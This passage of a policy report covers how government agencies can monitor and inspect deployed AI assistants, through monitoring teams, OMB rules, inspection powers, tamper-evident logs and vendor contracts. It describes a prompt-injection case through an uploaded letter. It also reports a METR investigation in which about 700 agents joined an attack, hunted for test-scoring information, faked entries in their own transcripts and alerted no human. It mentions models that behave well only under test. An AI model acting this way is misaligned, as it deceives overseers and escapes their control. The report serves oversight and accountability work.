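For the same reason, a separate team adds less cost than it might seem to. In the earlier examples, the benefits agency's caseworkers spent 100 hours a month grading a random sample and about 109 hours reading flags. That is roughly one and a half full-time jobs, and the agency would need those hours whichever team did the work. Separation adds a manager, some duplicated administration and time spent handing over cases.

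Small agencies have a harder problem, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on sample size and much less on traffic. An agency with 2,000 conversations a month, a hundredth of the benefits agency's traffic, would still have to grade about 860 of them to estimate a 2% error rate with the same margin. That would take 57 hours, more than half the time it takes the benefits agency.

Such an agency may not have the staff. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that many federal agencies lack critical capacity for overseeing algorithms, and a workshop participant warned that too few AI experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Large departments have shortages too. The title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports the view of an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. A small agency could share reviewers with similar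 agencies, or give one experienced caseworker a day a week for monitoring. Insisting on a separate team might leave the agency with no monitoring.

### Incentives

If the security team reported that the assistant gives 4,000 people wrong answers a month, the report would not improve any of the figures the team's managers look at. The staff who launched the assistant have a stronger reason to avoid the subject, because the finding would count against their project.

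Practitioners at NIST's workshops complained that organisations had little incentive to report incidents, and one asked how anybody could trust compliance monitoring that organisations do internally. These opinions do not show that separate teams find more errors.

The participant's question also applies to a separate monitoring team. It would have the same agency head as the security team, depend on the same budget and share the wish to avoid embarrassment. But insiders sometimes find problems, as the UK department's own analysis of its fraud model shows. A separate team inside the agency probably makes errors more likely to be found, but does much less to ensure that anyone outside hears about them.

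### Four kinds of separation

People who argue about a separate team may mean different things by "separate". An agency can separate data collection, staff, the reporting line or the power to act, and it can decide on each independently.

| What is separate | In the benefits agency | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Each team records the conversations in its own system | A fault in one system leaves the other intact | Two copies of private data, which may disagree |
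| Staff | Caseworkers judge answers; analysts investigate attacks | Reviewers know the benefit rules | Handovers between teams |
| Reporting line | Monitors answer to neither the security chief nor the head of the service | Findings are harder to bury | Monitors may lose touch with the service |
| Power to act | Monitors can pause the assistant themselves | Harm stops sooner | Unnecessary pauses |

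Most agencies would probably do best to have the behaviour monitoring and security teams share one data collection system but judge the data separately. Both teams need the conversation, the tool calls and the account log. These records are already difficult to join when several companies hold them, and a second collection system would make it harder.

If the security and monitoring teams share records but the security team alone decides what to record, it may keep only what it needs to investigate attacks and leave out the text of retrieved documents. The monitoring team should therefore help decide which fields the system stores. Sharing records also lets more people read claimants' conversations, so each team should see only what its work requires. US agencies have little official advice on this. According to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*, the Government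 Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended in March 2026 that OMB explain how to protect privacy when agencies evaluate and audit AI models that contain sensitive information.

The teams also need an agreed route for alerts. For the letter with the hidden instruction, it might work like this:

1. The model judge flags a conversation in which the assistant marked a claim as urgent for no apparent reason. The alert goes into a queue that both teams can see.
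2. A caseworker on the monitoring team opens the full record and finds the instruction in the letter. She passes the alert to security but keeps her own part of it open.
3. A security analyst traces the upload, preserves the logs and blocks the account.
4. The caseworker searches for other claims that the assistant wrongly marked as urgent and puts them back in their proper order.
5. The alert closes only when both of them have finished.

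Security staff would also send some alerts to the monitoring team. If they discover a stolen password, they can ask what the assistant disclosed to the thief. An alert about last year's savings limit would go to whoever maintains the rulebook and need not involve an analyst.

Handovers between the two teams can be dangerously slow. If the assistant starts reading out other people's addresses at 2 a.m., a monitoring team that works office hours will not see the alert until morning. The agency can avoid most of this delay by giving the night security staff a short list of events that require them to switch the assistant off. Either team could then pause the assistant, but both would have to agree to restart it.

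### Monitoring without the power to stop a system

Some writers doubt that monitoring alone controls anything. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that a monitor can detect some violations after they happen but cannot prevent them, and that anything with the authority and means to block an action is no longer a monitor. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, which describes what a system is doing, from assurance, which determines whether the system may stay in use.

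McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, supports his argument with a calculation. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which an agent can act. The chance that at least one of n independent actions escapes it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 100 actions and more than 99.9% for 1,000. But an action the monitor misses is usually harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor is no more likely to miss harmful actions than others, the chance of an unseen harmful action among 100 is only about 0.1%. An assistant that took 200,000 actions a month would still take two unseen harmful actions a month on average. Attackers look for gaps in monitoring, so the real figure could be higher.

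McCann's alternative is a design in which the AI system can only request an action, and a single gate checks every request against fixed rules before carrying it out. A rule that the case file must belong to the signed-in claimant would have kept the assistant out of the neighbour's file, which is better than detecting the mistake afterwards. But McCann limits his argument to actions, so the gate would not prevent wrong advice. He also says that such a system will faithfully enforce a bad rule, so people still need monitoring to notice when a rule is missing or wrong.

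The objection is still right about organisations. New York kept its chatbot running for almost two years after journalists published its errors, so knowing about the errors was not enough. A monitoring team does not need unlimited power to shut services down, and it might use that power too readily because it would not have to deal with the claimants left without help. A reasonable compromise is to let it pause the assistant, or one of its tools, for two days. The head of the service would then have to fix the problem, extend the pause or give written reasons for restarting.

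### What OMB requires of US agencies

The current rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21 that OMB issued in April 2025 to replace similar Biden administration guidance. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about claims for critical benefits, continued eligibility or possible fraud. The memorandum does not count systems that only follow rules written by people as AI, so it probably would not cover a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS.

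The benefits assistant would be a borderline case, because the agency might argue that it only gives information and that caseworkers make the decisions. But the woman with $9,000 in savings never applied, so no caseworker decided anything. OMB's list mentions the ability to apply for critical services, and an official who concluded that a listed use was not high-impact would have to tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing.

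OMB requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. Agencies must also give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to provide feedback. Monitoring must include testing and periodic human review, where feasible. Agencies must design it to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. OMB does not specify how often to review, what records to keep or who should do the work.

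OMB separates AI oversight from security only in part. Officials accept the risks of using an AI system through one process and authorise the system as secure through another. The Chief AI Officer must set up the monitoring of high-impact systems, but cybersecurity officials sit on the AI governance board that each large agency must convene, along with officials responsible for law, privacy, civil rights and other areas. An agency can also appoint its chief information officer as Chief AI Officer. Because the chief information officer often oversees the security chief, the same person could end up in charge of both behaviour and security monitoring.

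OMB requires independent review of a system's impact assessment, but not of monitoring after launch. The reviewer must be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the official accepting the risk must see any comments. OMB encourages agencies to let officials who are accountable for a system's results accept its risks. Those officials know the service well, but they have an interest in keeping the system running.

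Chief AI Officers have a similar conflict, because they must both promote AI use and oversee compliance. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a White House fact sheet that calls them "change agents and AI advocates". They can also waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system if they find in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. They must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Some agencies are stricter; the National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

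Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer approves them, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum duration. New York's chatbot, which these federal rules did not cover, was still officially a pilot when its errors came out, so calling a system a pilot does little to protect the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems that did not comply. Afterwards, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on inquiries to 28 agencies. Their answers and published inventories showed mixed progress:

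| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails; its inventory showed monitoring protocols in progress and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses; gave no information on appeals |
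| General Services Administration | Reported no terminations; did not sort its uses by risk |

FedScoop also named the departments of Homeland Security and Justice among those lagging. NASA's entry is the most relevant here because the parts it had not finished were monitoring and independent review. The agencies write the inventories themselves, and a completed field does not prove that anyone reads the system's outputs.

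Agencies also decide which of their systems the rules cover. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high impact. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The departments do different work, and FedScoop could not tell whether any use was misclassified. Still, the low share at a health department is surprising, because OMB's definition explicitly covers effects on human health.

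OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but "principal basis" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, said in August that uses supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. Behaviour records could help to settle such cases. If they showed that recruiters followed the AI system's recommendation 99 times out of 100, it would be hard to call the system a minor influence.

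### Independent validation in banks

Banks have much longer experience of having one group check another's models. In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, US regulators said that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it.

Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default. Its developers build and test it. Validators then examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and monitor whether it still works as the economy changes. Internal auditors check whether the validators did this work rigorously, without repeating it. In the benefits agency, the monitoring team would have the validators' role, and internal audit would check the monitoring team.

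On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. A behaviour monitor needs much the same qualities, and the requirement for standing supports the objection that a monitor without influence achieves little.

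The new guidance advises banks to consider conflicts of interest between groups such as developers and validators, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on organisational structure. That is encouraging for a small agency, which could get rigorous checking from a borrowed caseworker without creating a new department. But this flexibility also gives less protection against a bank that calls its validators independent while ignoring them. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

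The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. A bank with a chatbot like the benefits assistant has to work out suitable controls for itself. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators expect to ask banks how they use such models.

Even without that exclusion, the comparison would have limits. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while the benefits agency may never learn whether a claimant who gave up was entitled to money. A bank also loses money when its model underestimates the risk of default, so it has its own reason to find the error. When the assistant turns an eligible person away, the agency pays out less. Independence may therefore matter more in the benefits agency than in the bank.

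## What the power to inspect consists of, and its limits in privacy and secrecy

An independent reviewer achieves little if the agency won't let her see the assistant's conversations, or if she cannot tell anyone what she found. Inspection authority is a legal or contractual right to obtain behaviour records, test a system or act on the findings. Dividing it into seven powers is useful because an inspector often has only some of them.

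### Seven powers

| Power | A question it can answer about the benefits assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Require records | Will there be evidence if a claimant complains in six months? | Whether the answers were right |
| Hold records | Did anyone change a conversation after the complaint? | Whether the copy was complete when it arrived |
| Read records | What did the assistant tell claimants, and how often was it wrong? | How it would handle questions nobody has asked yet |
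| Test the live system | Does it give the right savings limit today? | What it told people last April |
| Question staff | Why did nobody remove the old page? | Whether their account is accurate |
| Order a change or halt | Do the wrong answers stop once the old page is gone? | Whether other faults remain |
| Publish | Do other claimants recognise the problem? | How many people it affected |

The powers to order a halt and to publish are mainly ways to act on findings, and they work best alongside the other powers. The journalists who exposed errors in New York's chatbot could only test it and publish their findings, so they could not find the cause of the errors or take the chatbot offline.

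### How much an inspector can see

The power to read can cover anything from a one-page summary to the model's inner workings. If the benefits agency reports an error rate of 2%, the inspector has to trust its definition of an error and its choice of conversations. She can check both with a sample of 1,500 conversations if she draws the sample herself. With the full records, she can also search for rare failures and trace everyone who received the same wrong answer. Access to the model's internals would let her study the calculations behind an answer.

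*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access can assess what a policy intends but not whether it works. For example, an inspector who saw only the agency's rule that caseworkers must read every flagged conversation would not know whether they followed it.

Outside researchers usually have what specialists call black-box access, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out: they can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough, for several reasons:

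- A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so testers tend to find only the failures they think to look for.
- Testers cannot examine a part of the system, such as an output filter, separately from the rest.
- A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Asking a language model to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation often does not match how the model reached it.

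Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and internal activity, and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without this access, she can only compare the model's answers and look for signs of pandering. White-box access also lets her check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If a classifier cannot use that activity to tell the two groups apart, she has stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. They acknowledge that such methods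 are still imperfect.

Deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The proposed remedies are software that lets auditors analyse the model but not copy it, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to test a system from outside, because such testing produces concrete evidence about the actual system at less risk. It also considers when they need more access. Its claim that test results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong now that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

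For the benefits assistant, inspecting the model's weights would probably be least useful, because an inspector could trace the outdated savings limit from the behaviour records alone. White-box access is more valuable when inspectors suspect a problem with the model itself, for example that it behaves well only during tests.

The time available also limits what an inspector can conclude. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) holds that black-box testing with little information and minimal time can give only basic assurance, which might be enough for a minor update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit of a few weeks would rely mainly on querying several versions of a system, while a more thorough one would take months and include interviews with staff and samples of training and testing logs.

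### What METR could establish at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually well-documented inspection by outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models involved were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The incident did not involve a government deployment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access to OpenAI. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They read messages from the improvised board where the agents had communicated, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to ask OpenAI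 for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate. The agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be effective.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the first visit. To find out how much was missing, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only a quarter of them to the transcripts it had provided. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search, including some duplicates. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely agent.

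The extra visits changed the findings. METR learned only on the third that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. It found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

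METR could not establish whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour, because both questions were outside the agreement. Even with the right to read records, it could not rule out that agents had altered some without leaving a trace. It also had to estimate when individual actions took place, because the transcripts did not give times, and resets of the agents' computing environments had erased some activity.

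The volume of text was another limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they overlooked for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A government inspector with a right to 200,000 conversations a month would also need staff and reliable tools.

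OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

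A commenter on a forum copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The criticism is fair, since METR could read records, question staff and publish only on terms that OpenAI accepted. It had no power to demand records, take them away or order a halt.

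### What behaviour records reveal about people

An inspector may most need to read the conversations that claimants least want her to see. For example, a woman who asks whether she can keep her payment if she leaves a violent partner might mention her children's school and the address where she is staying. Chat records can include details that a form would not collect, because people can type anything into a chat box.

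Removing names from the records only partly protects privacy. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help someone identify its user. They also cite a study in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit conversations. Sometimes the agency or vendor cannot share the records at all, because the law requires consent or because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

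Behaviour records also expose staff. If a caseworker uses an AI assistant, its records may show every question she asked and every suggestion she ignored, and a manager could use them to rank her against her colleagues. She might then stop asking about rules she finds confusing, or use an AI service on her own phone, where the agency cannot monitor it. Participants in NIST's workshops already saw personal accounts and devices as a problem. The agency could reduce the risk by promising to use the records to judge the system and not the staff, except in cases of serious misconduct.

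### An asylum office, a court and a classified network

The powers an inspector should have depend on who could be harmed by the inspection. Suppose an AI assistant summarises asylum interviews, and one summary leaves out that the police detained the applicant twice. The asylum office must keep both the interview and the summary, because it may deport the applicant before anyone notices the omission. An inspector has to compare the two, but a leak could endanger the applicant's relatives, so she should read them at the office and take no copies.

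The inspector can test the assistant on invented interviews to measure how often it omits important facts. She should also ask caseworkers whether they read the full interview before deciding. Halting the assistant would be fairly safe because caseworkers could go back to reading the full interviews, although decisions would take longer. When she publishes her findings, she has to leave out figures for very small groups, since a single refusal from one village could identify the applicant.

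When an AI tool drafts judgments, its records may contain arguments that the judge considered and rejected, which the losing party would be keen to see. The government is a party to many cases, so a ministry should not hold or read these records. A judge who expected officials to read them might also write more cautiously. A body within the judiciary could require, hold and read them instead.

An outside inspector could still test the drafting tool on invented cases, check whether the precedents it cites exist, publish the error rate, and question the vendor and the court's technical staff. But asking the judge why she accepted a paragraph comes close to reopening the case, which is a job for an appeal court. The court should decide whether to halt or change the tool, because an official who could alter it might influence open cases.

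An assistant in a classified system might summarise intelligence reports on a network with no outside connection. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked how anyone could monitor such a system, but they give no answer. An inspector with security clearance could require records, read them on site without taking copies away, test the assistant and question analysts. She could not send the records to a commercial AI model for evaluation, so any software she used would have to run inside the network. An order to halt the assistant might have to give analysts a short time to switch to another method.

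The power to publish findings is the hardest to use here. Publishing some findings would reveal sources, but an agency that decides alone what is secret can also hide its mistakes. Somebody outside the agency should settle disputes over redactions, and the inspector should be able to give her full report to people with clearance who do not answer to the agency.

### Safeguards and their costs

Each of the usual safeguards makes inspection less intrusive, but also makes some errors harder to find.

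| Safeguard | How it would work in the benefits agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised data | Reviewers see conversations without names or addresses | They cannot check the advice against the claimant's case file |
| Retention limits | The agency deletes conversations after a fixed period | Nobody can trace an error that comes to light later |
| Logged access | The system records who opened a conversation and why | Someone has to check the log, and it may reveal whom the inspector is investigating |
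| Cleared inspectors | Only people who have passed security checks can read sensitive records | Checks are slow and leave fewer people with the right expertise |
| Aggregate reports | The inspector publishes totals and hides small groups | Rare errors disappear, as they can in Clio's clusters |

The agency can reduce some of these harms by giving access in stages. Reviewers might grade 1,500 conversations under code numbers, while a separate official keeps the list that links the numbers to names. If they find 30 conversations with wrong answers, the official identifies only the claimants in those 30, so that a caseworker can check their files and contact them. The other 1,470 claimants remain unnamed unless something they typed identifies them.

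How long to keep conversations is harder to settle, because the agency needs them for slow appeals, but the longer it keeps them, the more a thief could steal. The agency could keep conversations that led to a complaint, an appeal or a flag and delete the rest sooner, but it would then lose the conversations of people who believed a wrong answer and never complained.

### Proving that nobody altered the records

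If the vendor holds the records, an inspector needs some assurance that the vendor has not edited them. A hash chain can provide this, because changing an entry almost certainly changes its hash, or fingerprint.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log in three steps:

1. The software numbers each new entry and records what happened.
2. It copies in the hash of the previous entry.
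3. It computes the new entry's own hash from the previous hash, the number and the contents.

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ is its hash, and H is the function that computes it. The hashes below are invented and shorter than real hashes of this kind, which are usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant asks about her $9,000 in savings | 0000 | a41c |
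| 2 | Assistant answers that the limit is $8,000 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Claimant signs out | 7be2 | c903 |

Suppose the vendor later changes the answer in entry 2 to $10,000. The hash of the altered entry might be 15fd, but entry 3 still contains 7be2, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

The vendor could hide the change by recalculating entry 2 and every entry after it. Somebody else can detect this only if they have an earlier copy of a hash. If the vendor sends the inspector its latest hash every night, it cannot secretly rewrite anything from before that night. The hash does not reveal the conversations. Without an outside copy, the inspector still has to trust the vendor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says the same of any log that an operator keeps under its own control.

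A hash chain also works with retention limits. *aiAuthZ* includes a fingerprint of the content in each entry's hash, so the agency can erase the content without breaking the chain. The inspector could then confirm that the system took a decision and what the outcome was, but could no longer read the conversation that led to it.

Numbering and hashing the records does not reveal a conversation that the software never recorded, because the next conversation takes the next number and every hash is still correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept of its own activity. The hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a similar recorder but states that it does not try to guarantee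 that every event reaches the log.

An inspector therefore needs a separate record for comparison, which could be the agency's ordinary web log. She could pick 100 chat messages at random from it and ask the vendor for the conversation behind each. If the vendor produces all 100, the rule of three suggests that no more than about 3% are missing. METR used the same principle when it traced messages to transcripts.

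### Who should monitor?

According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops asked who should monitor deployed AI systems, who is responsible for fixing what goes wrong, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The workshops left these questions open. Participants also asked how to reduce the burden on users, who may end up checking a system's answers themselves.

The question is easier to answer for each power separately. The benefits agency is responsible for the assistant's advice, so it needs to read the assistant's records every day and be able to halt it at once. An outside inspector could read a sample of the records each year, do her own tests and publish the results without operating the service. Someone outside the organisation that holds the records should also be able to check that they are complete.

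Whoever has these powers also needs to keep them over time. Workshop participants complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, and asked how to build something lasting. An inspector who visited the benefits agency once, in March, would find its assistant giving the correct savings limit, but would miss the wrong answers that began on 1 April.

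## Vendor or agency: who sees behaviour under government contracts

The contract between a vendor and an agency usually determines which of them can read an AI system's behaviour records. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over whether a vendor may limit what the military does with its model. The dispute shows unusually clearly why such contracts matter, although the government has blacked out much of the paperwork.

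### The case for each side

A vendor that trained its own model knows which tests the model failed and what changed in the latest release. It also has many customers. Suppose a fault causes one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations. The benefits agency, with 200,000 conversations a month, would have two cases a month, which its staff might dismiss as flukes. A vendor with 50 customers of that size would have 100 cases a month, enough to work out what they have in common.

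The vendor may also have good reasons to restrict how customers use its model. For example, a vendor that knows its model often confuses people with similar names may forbid customers to pick suspects with it. The vendor can't enforce that rule without some information about how customers use the model.

The agency can argue that it should see the assistant's behaviour because a claimant whom the assistant wrongly turns away appeals against the agency, not the vendor. The agency also holds the case file, and the claimant gave her information to a public body rather than a software company.

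An agency may also object to a company reviewing its lawful decisions. Suppose a legislature tells a benefits agency to use AI to look for overpayments, but the vendor's rules forbid investigating individuals. If the vendor's filter blocks the searches, the vendor's policy team has overruled elected lawmakers.

Vendors have a commercial interest too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. An agency that has staked its reputation on a new system has a similar conflict.

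The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The vendor's knowledge is a good reason to involve it in finding faults, since the agency didn't build the model. But the agency's legal responsibility is a good reason for it, rather than the vendor, to decide which lawful uses to make of the model. The question is harder when a contract forbids a particular use, because the vendor must then either know what the agency is doing or take its word that it is keeping the agreement.

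### What each side misses on an isolated network

When a system runs on a network with no outside connection, the vendor delivers the model and its filters, staff install them on machines inside the network, and the conversations never leave it. The vendor's usual monitoring stops unless somebody inside takes it over.

| Information | Agency | Vendor with no staff inside |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, retrieved documents and answers | Yes, if it records them | No |
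| What people did with the answers | Often | No |
| Whether the filters are still on | Yes | No |
| How the developer trained and tested the model | Only what the vendor shares | Yes, if it is the developer |
| The same fault at other customers | No | Yes, if it monitors them or they report it |

Suppose an analyst on an isolated government network asks an AI model to summarise a 60-page intelligence report. The report marks one source's claim as unconfirmed, but the summary leaves that word out. The agency has both texts but may treat the omission as a one-off. The vendor has learned from commercial customers that this release of the model drops such qualifications when summarising long documents. It has fixed the problem in the next release, but the agency's network still runs the old one.

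The agency and the vendor could share what they know without giving the vendor access to secrets. The vendor could send the agency a list of known faults with every release. When the system fails, the agency could rewrite the example with invented names and places, check that the fault still occurs, and send it to the vendor. This wouldn't expose uses that the contract forbids, because an agency breaking its contract wouldn't want to report itself.

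Vendor engineers with security clearance could work inside the network and read some of the records. But they would depend on the agency for access, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their own managers what they found.

### Claude Gov and the dispute over permitted uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic made Claude Gov, a version of its model for classified networks.

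*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the safeguards on Claude Gov. The blogger thezvi relied on public reports and unnamed private sources, and did not have the contract. By this account, Claude Gov could refuse requests, separate classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers on site could monitor queries. thezvi did not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' access or the Pentagon merely allowed it. A guarantee would have been much more useful once Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute.

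The same account says that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no person involved in the decision to kill. The Pentagon later asked for wording that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic was willing to relax some restrictions but not these two.

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Anthropic rejected that description. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that loopholes in current law allow practices such as mass surveillance using data that companies sell, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. A promise to obey the law would not prevent practices that the law allows.

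Under one disputed sentence, the department would ensure human oversight, monitor the system and keep the ability to override or disable it, "as appropriate". thezvi attributes this wording to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic's lawyers considered "as appropriate" an escape hatch, because the department could decide that an override was not appropriate. It might have a sound reason, such as stopping an enemy from using the override. Even without those two words, the sentence would have left the monitoring to the department and given Anthropic no right to any records.

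Anthropic seems to have had a limited view of what the military did with its model, even though it had safeguards and staff on the network. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Amodei, the head of the company, whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US forces used Claude in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets. An engineer with clearance might have known more and been unable to tell him.

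The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and began replacing its models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's estimate in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. A federal judge in California had overturned one designation in August, and the other was still before the appeals court in Washington when Michael spoke.

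### OpenAI's safeguards and the contract papers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026. The company says nobody may use its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, the company also claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the model's refusals and the filters around it.

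A safety stack is useful on an isolated network because its filters can block a request without sending anything to the vendor. But OpenAI also agreed to allow all lawful uses. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. The answer depends on contract wording that was not public when she wrote.

In March, after criticism from its own staff and customers, OpenAI added wording to the agreement, which chief executive Sam Altman posted. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reproduces it. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. This is much more specific than a promise to obey the law, but would be hard to enforce from behaviour records alone. A record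 might show that an analyst searched purchased location data for one phone, but a reviewer would still have to find out whether the phone's owner was American and why the analyst was looking.

The best evidence of what the contracts contain comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. Under all four of the 2025 agreements, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what risks they foresee, and the Pentagon can give them test data and briefings on its missions. These exchanges could help both sides find faults, but they are not the same as access to records of what a system did.

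OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows the company's engineers to work inside military commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might give OpenAI access to logs or reserve all monitoring for the Pentagon. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. The contract passages The Intercept quotes don't specify who keeps the logs, for how long, or who may read them.

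### "Minimal refusal rates"

The same lawsuit produced a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the phrase appears in an updated version of the contract, labelled P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

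OpenAI says that the document is an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the department removed it before signing. The Pentagon also says that the document was a draft and that the final contract has no such provision.

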